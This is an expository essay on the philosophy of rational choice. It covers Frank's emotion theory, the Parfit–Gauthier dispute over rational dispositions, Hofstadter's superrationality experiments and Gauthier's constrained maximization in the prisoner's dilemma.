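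A cheat who could fake the signs of a conscience would do better still, so the theory depends on those signs being hard to fake. An experiment by Reed and DeScioli suggests that people do respond to anger as the theory predicts. Participants proposed how to split one dollar with a responder, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. They first received her demand and a short video of her face. When she demanded 70%, they offered more on average if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded 50%, which was believable anyway, her expression made no difference. This is evidence that an angry face makes a doubtful threat more credible. But the responder was an actress with a prepared message, so the result is also evidence that a trained person can produce an angry face on request.

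More recent work looks at where the anger comes from. In *Promises and Punishment*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) use a theory in which people become willing to pay to punish others when they get less than they expected. Talking beforehand can change those expectations. *Credible Threats* (2025) reports an experiment in which threats changed players' expectations, led to more costly punishment and deterred exploitation. On this account, making a threat can help create the anger that would lead someone to carry it out.

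Whether an angry or guilty person acts rationally depends partly on what counts as a payoff. The title of Frank's article suggests counting the emotion, in which case the person simply has different payoffs, like Schelling's truly vengeful threatener. If only money or survival counts, the person loses by acting on the emotion, even though the disposition to do so is profitable, and the question about Parfit's driver returns. Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel argue in *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) that Frank's theory depends on a version of Gauthier's view. They reject that version and ask how much of Frank's theory can survive without it.

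### Whether the act is rational too

Writers on nuclear deterrence had already split over this question. Dworkin (1985) reports in *Nuclear Intentions* that Kavka and Lewis thought making a threat and carrying it out raise logically independent questions, while he and Gauthier thought that if the threat is justified, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

The stranded driver is the best case for Gauthier's side. He judges the ride worth its price, and nothing he learns on the way home changes that. If he thought paying would be irrational, he might be unable to promise it sincerely and so be left in the desert. It seems odd for a theory of rational choice to count the whole arrangement as rational but the payment, the part he finds unpleasant, as irrational. Gauthier argued similarly that people who accept deterrent policies "cannot consistently reject the actions they require".

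Parfit replied that the policies don't require the actions. The stranded driver gets home because the other driver can tell that he is disposed to pay. He pays only after he has been rescued, so the payment doesn't help to rescue him. Likewise, drinking the toxin doesn't help to win the million, which is already in the bank. One can welcome a disposition and still regard some of the acts it leads to as regrettable side effects.

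Parfit argued that a useful belief may be false, so even if the driver can't become trustworthy without believing that paying is rational, it may not be. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only someone called Bertie in a pink bow tie can act rationally, they would have a reason to acquire that belief, but it would still be false. The self-interest theory also can't support the belief that it is rational to keep promises against one's own interest. The theory implies that keeping such promises is irrational, so if the theory is true, the belief is false. If the theory is false, its implication that we should adopt the belief is no evidence that the belief is true.

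Parfit also constructed a case in which a sane person acts on a belief it was rational for him to acquire. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb that could destroy the island and has made himself someone who always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work as his slave. The slave's best way out is to become someone who always ignores threats and believes that ignoring them is rational. Nobody gains by threatening such a person, so once he changes, the slavery ends. Then the bomb's owner absent-mindedly threatens to blow them both up unless the former slave brings him a coconut. The former slave refuses, as he knew he would, and both die.

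Refusing to hand over the coconut is irrational if anything is, so the case refutes the principle that it is rational to act on any disposition or belief that it was rational to acquire. One could object that this disposition failed to prevent threats, as it was meant to, whereas the stranded driver's disposition worked. Parfit later supposed that ignoring threats had already saved the man's life, so the disposition had done him more good than harm. Even then, Parfit saw no reason for the man to die for a coconut.

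The driver's position still differs in that he expected to pay when he made the promise and received something in return, while the man on the island had every reason to expect that he would never have to die for refusing a threat. Parfit denied that the advantages of being trustworthy make it rational to keep a promise that is against one's interests, but he allowed that there may be other grounds for thinking it rational.

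## Hofstadter's superrationality and earlier arguments from symmetry, 1966 to 1985

Schelling's bargainers and Parfit's stranded driver gain by letting someone else see what they will do. The players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can't do this, because they choose separately and neither can observe the other's character. Starting in the 1960s, a few writers argued that such players may still have a reason to cooperate, because each knows that the other is rational and faces the same choice, and so can expect the other to decide as he does. Hofstadter made this argument famous in 1983, but the game theorist Anatol Rapoport and the philosopher Lawrence Davis had already published versions of it.

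### Rapoport and Davis on symmetry

J. V. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the argument to Rapoport's book *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966) and a paper that Davis published in 1977. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Both players are completely rational. Each knows this about the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on.
2. They face the same choice, so whatever one finally decides, the other will decide too.
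3. The result will therefore be mutual cooperation or mutual defection.
4. Each player gets more from mutual cooperation, so each should cooperate.

Rapoport did not insist on the argument. Marinoff, in *Strategic Interaction in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes his view that either rationality is not well defined for games like this one, or it gives paradoxical results when defined as it is for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Rapoport later suggested splitting the concept into individual and collective rationality. Davis defended the symmetry argument again in 1985. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), he was trying to show that cooperation is the rational choice under certain conditions.

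The second step is the demanding one, since real players are never sure to match. Marinoff works out how likely a match has to be. Write T for the payoff from defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone, and let x be the probability that the other player does the same as you. Cooperating is worth xR + (1 − x)S and defecting is worth xP + (1 − x)T, so cooperating is better when

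(R − P)/(T − S) > (1 − x)/x.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, x must be above 5/7, the figure EDT gives for psychological twins. T − S is larger than R − P in every prisoner's dilemma, so x must always be above one half. Marinoff objects that the players have no good way to estimate x. They can't talk, and in a single game they have no record of each other's choices, so two people who would both gladly cooperate may underestimate each other and defect.

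### Nigel Howard's metagames

Rapoport came to favour another solution, by the game theorist Nigel Howard, and wrote about it in *Scientific American* in 1967. Howard published a book on it in 1971. He asked what would happen if a player could choose knowing the other's strategy, and called the resulting game a metagame.

Suppose Column knows what Row will do. Column then has four possible policies: always cooperate, always defect, copy Row, or do the opposite of Row. This does not help by itself, because mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But now suppose that Row also knows which of the four policies Column has adopted and can respond differently to each. Row has sixteen ways to do so, and one of them is to cooperate with a copier and defect against everyone else:

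| Column's policy | Row's response | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | Defect | 5 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| **Copy Row** | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| **Do the opposite of Row** | Defect | 5 | 0 |

Column does best by copying Row's choice, and Row would do worse by responding differently to any of Column's policies. Neither player gains by changing policy, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Rapoport concluded that individual and collective rationality no longer conflict at this level.

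This works even if the players are not alike, but they need to know each other's policies, which the original prisoners don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such a policy is presumably an intention that the other player can observe, and that it is unclear why he should expect you to carry it out when you could gain by ignoring it. Nash's threats have the same problem without an umpire. Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, objected that metagames leave the paradox of rationality unsolved. Nigel Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, called his solution descriptive rather than normative.

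### Lewis on replicas

Other writers connected the dilemma with Newcomb's problem. The political scientist Steven Brams noted that the dilemma's payoffs are those of a Newcomb problem made symmetrical. In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975), he proposed resolving the dilemma by assuming that the players can predict each other's choices, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two problems differ only in inessential details.

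In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000 that is in front of him. If he leaves it, his partner receives $1,000,000. Three things are then true of each prisoner:

1. He can take the thousand or leave it.
2. He may also get a million, but nothing he does now affects whether he gets it.
3. He gets the million if and only if his partner leaves the other thousand.

Newcomb's problem differs only in the last line, where the chooser gets the million if and only if someone has predicted that he will leave the thousand. Lewis removed this difference in stages. The prediction doesn't have to come first, as long as the choice can't affect it. No one even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that could support one. One such process is to put a replica of the chooser in the same situation and see what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom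 copy or a pattern of bits in a computer, and it might be a poor replica. The most readily available replica is another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner.

Lewis also showed that even a poor replica can be enough for EDT to favour leaving the thousand. EDT favours this once the replica's reliability, averaged over the two choices, exceeds 50.05%, the same threshold as for Newcomb's predictor. That is barely better than a coin toss, so a stranger could easily be reliable enough.

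Lewis nevertheless accepted the dominance argument, and thought that a prisoner should take the thousand even if he is certain that the other will decide as he does. He thought the link between the two problems was important because prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life", so nobody could dismiss Newcomb's problem as too bizarre to matter.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, holds that only some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends Lewis against criticism from José Luis Bermúdez.

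### Hofstadter's argument

In his May column for *Scientific American*, *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter (1983) described tournaments in which cooperative programs did well at repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In June he turned to the one-shot game, where a player has "nothing to rely on except pure reason". Hofstadter (1985) reprinted the June column and its September sequel, with postscripts, in *Sanity and Survival*.

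Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends, asking each to choose once between C (cooperate) and D (defect). He would match each choice against those of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. If all cooperated, each would get $57 in total, and if all defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95 and leave the others with $54 each. He told them to get as much money as they could for themselves, without trying to beat the others or planning to share, so generosity was not supposed to affect their choices.

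Hofstadter thought the answer was C, to cooperate. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 if they calculate correctly, although neither influences the other. Similarly, if reasoning can settle what to do in the dilemma, it must give everyone the same answer, or the choice would be a matter of taste. Twenty ideal reasoners will therefore all choose C or all choose D. Each prefers the $57 from all choosing C to the $19 from all choosing D, so each should cooperate.

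Hofstadter knew that many readers would take this for a belief in magic, especially if the other players had already sealed their answers in envelopes. He replied with the division problem again. If you write 49, then find your mistake and change it to 39, you expect to find 39 in the other envelopes too, but you don't think your correction changed what is in them. In the same way, a player who reasons her way to C learns something about what the others have written without affecting it. Yudkowsky's example of two calculators illustrated the same point 26 years later.

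Hofstadter added that hoping to be the only defector is self-defeating. Suppose Jane shares your taste in music, and you want her to go to a concert you plan to miss and tell you about it. The closer her taste is to yours, the more useful her report would be, but the less likely she is to go. A player who hopes to exploit people who think like him is in a similar position.

However, each player must not only be rational but also rely on the others to be rational, to rely on everyone else to be rational, and so on without end. Hofstadter called such players superrational. His recursive definition is deliberately circular: superrational thinkers take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers. A player only has to notice that everyone's position is the same and ask which choice would be best if everyone made it, instead of working through endless layers of reasoning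 about reasoning.

The comparison with arithmetic makes it plausible that ideal reasoners will agree, but not that they will cooperate. Someone who accepts the dominance argument can grant that they will agree and conclude that they will all defect for $19. Also, nobody solves an arithmetic problem by asking which answer it would be best for everyone to give. A class that would win a prize if every pupil wrote 49 would have a reason to write 49, but 507 divided by 13 would still be 39. Hofstadter warned that "Take your pick" was a misleading way to put his advice, and that a player should be just as confident that the others will agree if his reasoning leads to D. Hofstadter's argument therefore needs the further principle that a rational player compares only outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice. Ken Binmore and other game theorists later attacked this step as the fallacy of the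 twins.

### Choosing by dice

Hofstadter also considered whether superrational players might do better by choosing at random. Suppose two players each cooperate with probability p, rolling separate dice. Both cooperate with probability p², a player defects alone with probability p(1 − p), and both defect with probability (1 − p)². A player who cooperates alone gets nothing, so each player's expected payoff is

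3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².

The slope, 3 − 2p, is positive for every p from 0 to 1, so the payoff rises from 1 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1. Cooperating with certainty is therefore best.

The dominance argument instead holds fixed the other player's probability q of cooperating. The expected payoff is then 1 + 4q − p(1 + q), which is highest when p is 0, meaning the player is certain to defect. Setting q equal to p gives Hofstadter's formula.

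Cooperating with certainty is not always the superrational choice. If the payoff for defecting alone were 10 instead of 5, two players who each cooperated with probability 2/3 would expect about 3.67 each, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. Hofstadter had excluded such cases in his May column by requiring that the average of T and S be less than R.

In Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma", an eccentric trillionaire tells twenty leading rational thinkers that one of them can win a billion dollars by being the only one to send a telegram. The players can't communicate or agree to share. Nobody wins if all twenty send telegrams or if none does. If each sends one with probability p, the chance of exactly one telegram is 20p(1 − p)¹⁹, which is highest at p = 1/20. Each player should therefore roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one chosen face comes up. The chance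 that someone wins is then about 38%, and each player's chance is a little under 2%.

A player whose roll comes up wrong has no chance of winning unless he sends a telegram anyway, so he may wonder why he should not. Hofstadter answered that someone who would send one never really decided to abide by the die. He imagined a button that would roll the die and act irrevocably on the result, but thought that a superrational player could do without it.

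Symmetry alone does not justify this restraint. After a bad roll, a player might reason that everyone else with a bad roll is in the same position, so they should all roll again. If they did, his chance of winning would rise from zero to about 0.7%. But the chance that someone wins would fall from 38% to about 28%, so the players would not have chosen this policy at the start. To hold back, a player has to keep to the plan that was best before he saw his roll. Hofstadter assumes that he will, whereas Schelling would have wanted the button.

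### The friends and the lottery

Fourteen of the twenty friends defected and six cooperated. The defectors received $43 each and the cooperators $15. Axelrod, who had run the tournaments of repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a game played only once. Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate and couldn't find a way to justify it. None of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports had used his argument. One had tossed a coin, another didn't want to appear in an international journal as a defector, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it.

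The most instructive answer came from Scott Buresh, who used himself as a sample. He felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, so he guessed that six or seven of the twenty players would cooperate. That was almost exactly right. He then treated the number as fixed, calculated that he would get about three times as much by defecting, and defected. His example suggests that people can believe others think as they do and still reject Hofstadter's conclusion.

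The trial is evidence that bright people do not arrive at superrationality unprompted. It is weaker evidence about whether the argument is sound, since Hofstadter claimed only that cooperation is right among players who all rely on one another to see it. He later regretted not stressing the players' rationality in his letter. Still, the friends were much less alike than his reasoning assumed. Two friends picked at random would have given the same answer about 56% of the time, well below 5/7 and no more than if they had chosen independently.

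The June column also announced a lottery whose prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Anyone could enter any number of times by writing that number on a postcard. Hofstadter guessed that 10,000 people would think about it seriously, and worked out that each should roll a die with about 6,667 sides and enter once if a chosen side came up.

This gives an average of 1.5 entries. The die has fewer sides than the number of players because a second entry only halves the prize, whereas in the Platonia dilemma a second entry means nobody wins. The chance that nobody entered would be 22%, but the expected prize would be nearly $520,000. A 10,000-sided die would make it more likely that nobody entered and lower the expected prize to about $485,000.

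Instead, he received over 2,000 postcards and letters, of which 1,133 were for a single entry, 33 for a million, nine for a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) and fourteen for a googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros). Some readers filled their cards with definitions of numbers so large that he could not tell whose was the largest, and the prize was effectively zero.

Hofstadter refused to count the people who had entered once as cooperators, because they had not rolled a die. Their entries alone would have reduced the prize to about $883. But we can't tell from the postcards how many readers reasoned as he had hoped, since nearly all such readers would have rolled the wrong number and not entered. A few wrote to say that they had done this. A single reader, risking only the postage, could reduce the prize to almost nothing by claiming a googolplex of entries, whatever the others did.

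### How alike the players must be

In September Hofstadter applied the argument to large populations. He wrote that a typical member of a group must act as if many others were repeating his choice, and gave voting and saving water in a drought as examples. But strangers are much less alike than ideal reasoners, so it matters how many of them have to think the same way for the argument to work.

Suppose that k of the twenty players in Hofstadter's first trial are superrational, that they know this, and that everyone else is sure to defect. Each of the k gets 3(k − 1) dollars if they all cooperate and $19 if they all defect, so they should cooperate if there are at least eight of them. Seven would get only $18 each by cooperating, so they would defect. Superrational players can therefore have reason to cooperate even when most players defect, but someone who thinks she is the only superrational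 player does not.

Other games leave much less room for doubt. Robert Wolf, a logician who had argued for defecting, invented one that Hofstadter called Wolf's dilemma. Twenty former classmates sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes their button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who don't get nothing. Hofstadter thought the right choice was obviously not to push. Wolf said he would push, even if the others were all logicians.

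A player who expects everyone else to hold back does best by holding back too, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. The only reason to push is fear that someone else will. Hofstadter described how this fear could grow. You suspect that one of the twenty may waver slightly, and that makes you waver. You then realize that the others are probably wavering for the same reason, so it becomes likely that somebody will push. Everyone can see this, so everyone pushes. He called this "reverberant doubt", and thought that clever people would fall into it faster than slow ones. The doubt spreads because players believe that others think as they do, which is the same belief that supports cooperation in his main argument.

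The slide is less inevitable than he made it sound. If each of the other nineteen players holds back with probability h, independently of the rest, holding back is worth $1,000 × h¹⁹ on average. This is more than the $100 for pushing as long as h is above about 0.886. If each of the others has a 5% chance of pushing, somebody will probably push, yet holding back is still worth about $377. A player who works this out has no reason to waver more. The slide starts only if he thinks each of the others has at least about an 11% chance of pushing. That threshold falls as the group grows, to about one in 430 with 1,000 players.

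## Gauthier's constrained maximization, 1975 to 2013

Hofstadter's superrational players cooperate because each assumes the others reason as he does. The philosopher David Gauthier also defended cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. His players must be able to tell cooperators from cheats, but they don't have to be alike. He published a first version of the idea in 1975, gave it its best-known form in the book *Morals by Agreement* (1986), and was still revising it in 2013.

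### The egoist's problem

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagined a Fool who asks why he should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him more. Hobbes wanted a sovereign to punish people who break agreements. In *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, Uzan-Milofsky (2006) calls this a political answer and sees Gauthier's work as a search for a moral one, in which people keep agreements without anyone forcing them to.

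Gauthier did not see the connection with game theory at first. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) recalls reading a paper on morality and self-interest to an audience, probably in November 1965. Afterwards, Howard Sobel took him aside, sketched a matrix and told him he was talking about the prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier still thought the conflict had no solution. In 1967 he wrote that a person who needs a non-moral reason to be moral cannot have one, a view he later retracted.

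One of his examples shows how common the conflict is. Ten people can each pay $5 for a unit of some public good, and each unit is worth $1 to each of them. If all pay, each gets $10 worth of the good for $5. But whatever the others do, a person's own $5 buys him only $1 worth, so ten egoists would all decline to pay and the good would not be provided.

An egoist can say that this isn't his fault. He makes the best choice he can given what the others do, and it is their choices that hurt him. If he wants a better result, he should support penalties for not paying. Gauthier agreed that the egoist makes no mistake within any one situation. But an egoist's way of choosing also affects which situations he gets into. People who expect him to cheat will not cooperate with him, so he has worse opportunities than a cooperator does.

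Gauthier called penalties an external constraint. Like Schelling's forfeits, they change a person's options or payoffs, but the person still maximizes as before. Gauthier wanted an internal constraint, which changes how the person chooses while the options and payoffs stay the same.

### Two kinds of maximizer

A straightforward maximizer chooses the act with the highest expected utility each time she acts. A constrained maximizer is willing to do her part in a joint plan that would be beneficial and fair if everyone followed it, but only if she expects to end up better off than if everyone maximized straightforwardly. In the prisoner's dilemma, she cooperates with a player she expects to cooperate, although defecting would give her more utility, and she defects against anyone else.

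The fairness condition matters when there are several ways to cooperate, and Gauthier used a separate theory of bargaining to choose among them. The prisoner's dilemma has only one plausible cooperative outcome, so his argument about the dilemma doesn't depend on that theory.

A constrained maximizer who expects her partner to cooperate will do so even in the last round of a long series of games, when cooperating can no longer build a reputation. A straightforward maximizer may cooperate in early rounds, but he will defect in the last. Gauthier applied his argument to a person who knows that she will face only one such dilemma in her life.

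The argument has two steps:

1. Choose a disposition by its expected utility. Suppose players can recognize each other's dispositions without error. With Hofstadter's payoffs, a constrained maximizer gets 3 from a partner of her own kind and 1 from a straightforward maximizer. A straightforward maximizer gets 1 from everybody. It is therefore better to be a constrained maximizer.
2. Count the acts that the best disposition produces as rational. Cooperating is then rational, even though defecting would have paid 5.

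Gauthier called the agent's first step "the egoist's last act as an egoist". *Morals by Agreement* describes someone who "chooses, on utility maximizing grounds, not to make further choices on those grounds", in a passage that MacIntosh (1989) quotes in *Two Gauthiers?*.

The first version, in "Reason and Maximization" (1975), already had this structure. Gauthier argued that straightforward maximization is not "self-supporting", since someone who used it to choose a conception of rationality would choose a different one. In a reply published the same year, Sobel objected that whether a way of choosing benefits the person who has it is a separate question from whether it is rational.

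### How well the players must read each other

Perfect recognition is a strong assumption, and in 1975 Gauthier thought his argument needed much less. He argued that a constrained maximizer has at least some chance of making and keeping an agreement, while a straightforward maximizer has none, so the constrained maximizer must expect to do better. Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, points out that this doesn't follow. A constrained maximizer who misjudges people will sometimes cooperate with a cheat, so she can expect to do better only if her gains from successful agreements outweigh these losses.

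*Morals by Agreement* takes the losses into account. It treats people as translucent, so others can detect their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. The payoff is 1 for exploiting a cooperator, u″ for joint cooperation, u′ for joint defection and 0 for being exploited. A share r of the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, she mistakes him for a cooperator with probability q and is exploited.

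| Partner | Constrained maximizer gets | Straightforward maximizer gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained (share r)** | u″ with probability p, otherwise u′ | 1 with probability q, otherwise u′ |
| **Straightforward (share 1 − r)** | 0 with probability q, otherwise u′ | u′ |

Everyone can count on u′ as a starting point. A constrained maximizer gains u″ − u′ whenever she and a partner recognize each other, and loses u′ whenever someone exploits her, so on average she gets

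u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − u′ whenever he exploits somebody, so on average he gets

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

The first expression is larger than the second when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains by exploiting someone with what two cooperators each gain by working together. The second reflects the danger of meeting cheats, which grows as r falls.

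If u′ is 1/3, u″ is 2/3 and half the population are constrained maximizers, the two terms are 2 and 1, so p must be more than three times q. When p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, a constrained maximizer expects a utility of 0.45 and a straightforward maximizer expects 0.40. When p is 0.6 and q is 0.3, the constrained maximizer expects about 0.38 and the straightforward maximizer about 0.43, so cheating gives the higher expected utility.

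With these payoffs the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/r. The ratio has to exceed 2 even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, and 11 when only one person in ten is. A few cooperators among egoists would therefore have to be very good judges of character or meet mostly each other. Heath adds that each player must know how good the others are at detection, know that the others know this, and so on. Otherwise a constrained maximizer cannot be confident that a partner has recognized her.

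### What people can detect

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this ability in 1993. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, describe the experiment and combine its results with those of five later studies. Frank and his colleagues had 99 strangers talk in groups of three for 30 minutes. The participants knew that a prisoner's dilemma would follow, so anyone planning to defect had a reason to seem cooperative. Each then played with both of the others and predicted what each would do, for a total of 198 predictions. A player got $3 for exploiting a partner, $2 for joint cooperation, $1 for joint defection and nothing for being exploited.

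The predictions were more accurate than chance. Most of the later studies confirmed this, though one of the three by Sparks and colleagues found no sign of accuracy. Across all six studies, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner went on to cooperate as when the partner defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57).

Dividing the dollar payoffs by three gives the values of u′ and u″ in the example above, so we can compare this accuracy with Gauthier's condition. His formula first needs an adjustment, because it assumes that two constrained maximizers who fail to recognize each other both defect. One of them might instead trust the other and lose by it. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) adds this possibility to the model as accidental exploitation. If players judge each other independently and half the population are constrained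 maximizers, the condition for these payoffs is that constrained maximizers trust cooperators more than three times as often as they trust cheats.

The players in these experiments were far less accurate than that. Their odds of trusting a cooperator were 2.19 times their odds of trusting a defector, so if they trusted 90% of cooperators, they also trusted about 80% of defectors. To trust 90% of cooperators and only 30% of defectors, they would have needed a ratio of 21. Being more suspicious of everybody would not have been enough either, because with a ratio of 2.19 they could never trust cooperators more than 2.19 times as often as defectors.

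The same skill could be enough in a gentler dilemma. Suppose joint cooperation is worth 0.9 and joint defection 0.1, so that players gain a lot by cooperating and little more by cheating. With half the population constrained, the ratio has to exceed only 1.25. Players with the pooled accuracy who trusted half of all defectors would trust about 69% of cooperators, a ratio of 1.37. Whether a constrained player does better therefore depends heavily on the stakes, and the conditions are most favorable when the temptation to cheat is weak.

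The experiments are better evidence about whether people can detect who will cooperate than about whether those people cooperate for Gauthier's reasons. A participant may have cooperated out of sympathy, or because she expected to run into her partners again on campus. Sparks and colleagues think that half an hour of conversation may have created this expectation, even though the 1993 experiment did not reveal anyone's choice to the other players.

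### Pretending to be a cooperator

If someone benefits from looking like a constrained maximizer, he may benefit even more from looking like one and cheating. In the model, a skilful pretender is a straightforward maximizer with a high q. If nobody can tell him from a constrained maximizer, p/q is 1. The first term of Gauthier's condition is always greater than 1, so the pretender does better whatever the payoffs.

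Gauthier granted that pretence is sometimes the best policy, but he denied that anyone had shown it always is. Other people may be too good at detecting it, or keeping up the act may be too much of a strain. He also expected cooperators to get better at recognizing each other, since they gain so much by it. But pretenders also gain by improving, and nothing in his argument implies that cooperators will stay ahead. *Morals by Agreement* concedes that a purely economic man would have no reason to be fair if he had the ring of Gyges, which in Plato's story makes its wearer invisible. Binmore and other game theorists later went further and attacked the idea that rational players would have dispositions for others to read.

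### Keeping the disposition when the time comes

A second objection is that the disposition may not last. Suppose the players in a prisoner's dilemma move one after the other, and your partner has cooperated because she could see that you were a constrained maximizer. The disposition now brings you no further benefit in this game. You acquired it because you reasoned that you should have whichever disposition has the highest expected utility, and the same reasoning now favours dropping it and defecting.

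MacIntosh turned this into a dilemma for Gauthier. If a rational agent can drop the disposition, it will do so when the time comes, so others, foreseeing this, will refuse to cooperate. If the agent cannot drop it, the disposition works like a hypnotic compulsion or a machine the agent has installed in itself. The agent then cooperates against its own preferences, and it is hard to see how the act can be voluntary or rational. But Gauthier wanted people to comply voluntarily, and he defined rational choice as choice that best satisfies one's present preferences.

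Gauthier writes in his book that he does not justify particular acts of cooperation as maximizing, but explains them by a general disposition and justifies the disposition. MacIntosh answered that explaining an act by its cause doesn't make it rational. Passages like Gauthier's suggest that a constrained maximizer has rationally arranged to behave irrationally, which is how Parfit described the man who takes the drug.

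MacIntosh's own solution was to change what the agent wants. With Hofstadter's payoffs, suppose you come to care about cooperating with people who share this preference, so that doing so is worth more than 2 extra to you. Cooperating with such a partner is then worth more than the 5 you would get by defecting. You cooperate freely, you maximize your utility, and you have no reason to change back. Your original preferences also gave you a good reason to make the change, since it gets you 3 from like-minded partners instead of 1.

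On this reading, however, the maximization is no longer constrained, and two people who have changed in this way no longer face a prisoner's dilemma when they meet. Gauthier expected people in a decent society to learn to feel guilty about cheating, but he did not want his argument to depend on such feelings. An argument that works only for people who dislike cheating would not answer the Fool.

Another reply is that being able to drop a disposition does not make it rational to do so. On some accounts of intention, a rational person does not reconsider a settled intention unless something relevant has changed, and a partner cooperating as expected is not such a change. McClennen's resolute choice is a theory of this kind.

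MacIntosh also noticed that two conditional cooperators may wait forever if each will cooperate only once the other has decided to. The condition therefore has to be about what the other player is like rather than what he decides. Peter Danielson later tried to make such conditions precise by writing the players as computer programs.

### From a rational person to a rational act

Gauthier's second step, that rational dispositions make for rational acts, underlies the dispute about keeping the disposition. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this the Inheritance Principle, because the act inherits its rationality from the disposition. He traces the disagreement between Gauthier and Parfit to their different starting points. Parfit starts from the aim of the self-interest theory and assesses acts and dispositions separately against it. The two assessments can differ, just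 as a utilitarian can hold that the best character will sometimes lead a person to do the wrong thing. Gauthier's second step starts from an ideal of the rational person and judges acts by what such a person would do.

Darwall found a tension here. Gauthier's first step recommends a disposition because it serves the agent's utility. If utility is the standard for dispositions, Gauthier needs a reason not to apply it directly to acts too, where it favours defecting. The second step would be easier to defend with an independent account of what a rational person is, such as Kant had. But Gauthier wanted to start from the egoist's own premises, so he could not simply assume such an account.

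### Whether constraint maximizes utility

Sobel returned to the subject in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (1993). He still rejected the idea that a disposition is rational whenever it is useful. Someone may be sure that only people who don't want wealth ever get it, he argued, and still rationally want wealth for what it makes possible. But he concentrated on Gauthier's first step, and denied that Gauthier had shown that constraint has the higher utility even among people who can read each other perfectly.

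One problem is that Gauthier's chooser takes everyone else's disposition as fixed. Sobel asked what happens if other people's dispositions depend on the chooser's. Franssen similarly concluded that the argument may apply only to a single rational actor who enters a population that simply follows rules.

In the example with payoffs of 1/3 and 2/3, if p is four times q, the formula implies that constraint is the better choice only if more than a third of the population are constrained maximizers. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, they can't take that proportion, r, as given, because it depends on what they all choose. In a population that starts with few cooperators, no one has a reason to become cooperative, even though everyone would gain if they all did.

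Sobel also described a dilemma with three prisoners, in which one can benefit from the constraint of the other two. Row and Column are constrained maximizers, and the third player, Level, is a straightforward maximizer. Whatever the others do, each player does better by confessing. But Row and Column get 3 each if they stay silent while Level confesses, and only 2 each if all three confess, so they stay silent. Level benefits without contributing, and would do worse if he joined them.

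Row, by contrast, does better as a constrained maximizer. If he became a straightforward maximizer, he would confess. Column would then get only 1 by staying silent, so Column would confess too, and Row's payoff would fall from 3 to 2. The better disposition can therefore depend on a player's position in the game. The case also contradicts Gauthier's claim that a cooperative arrangement will break down if it fails to exclude straightforward maximizers.

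### Threats, predictors and assurances

Gauthier first extended the theory to threats. In "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984) he argued that if adopting a policy of retaliation is rational, so is retaliating should deterrence fail. By this argument, Kavka's nation should retaliate after an attack, even though doing so only adds to its losses. This is harder to accept than cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximizer who cooperates receives the benefit for which she adopted the disposition, whereas the nation retaliates only after its policy has failed. According to MacIntosh, Mark Vorobej objected in 1986 that the reasoning for adopting such a policy also supports abandoning it once deterrence has failed.

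In 1989 Gauthier published a paper on Newcomb's problem, "In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor". The two steps of his argument for constrained maximization apply easily to the problem, because a reliable predictor is like a partner who reads dispositions very well. The disposition to take one box has the higher expected value, so if acts inherit the rationality of the best disposition, taking one box is rational.

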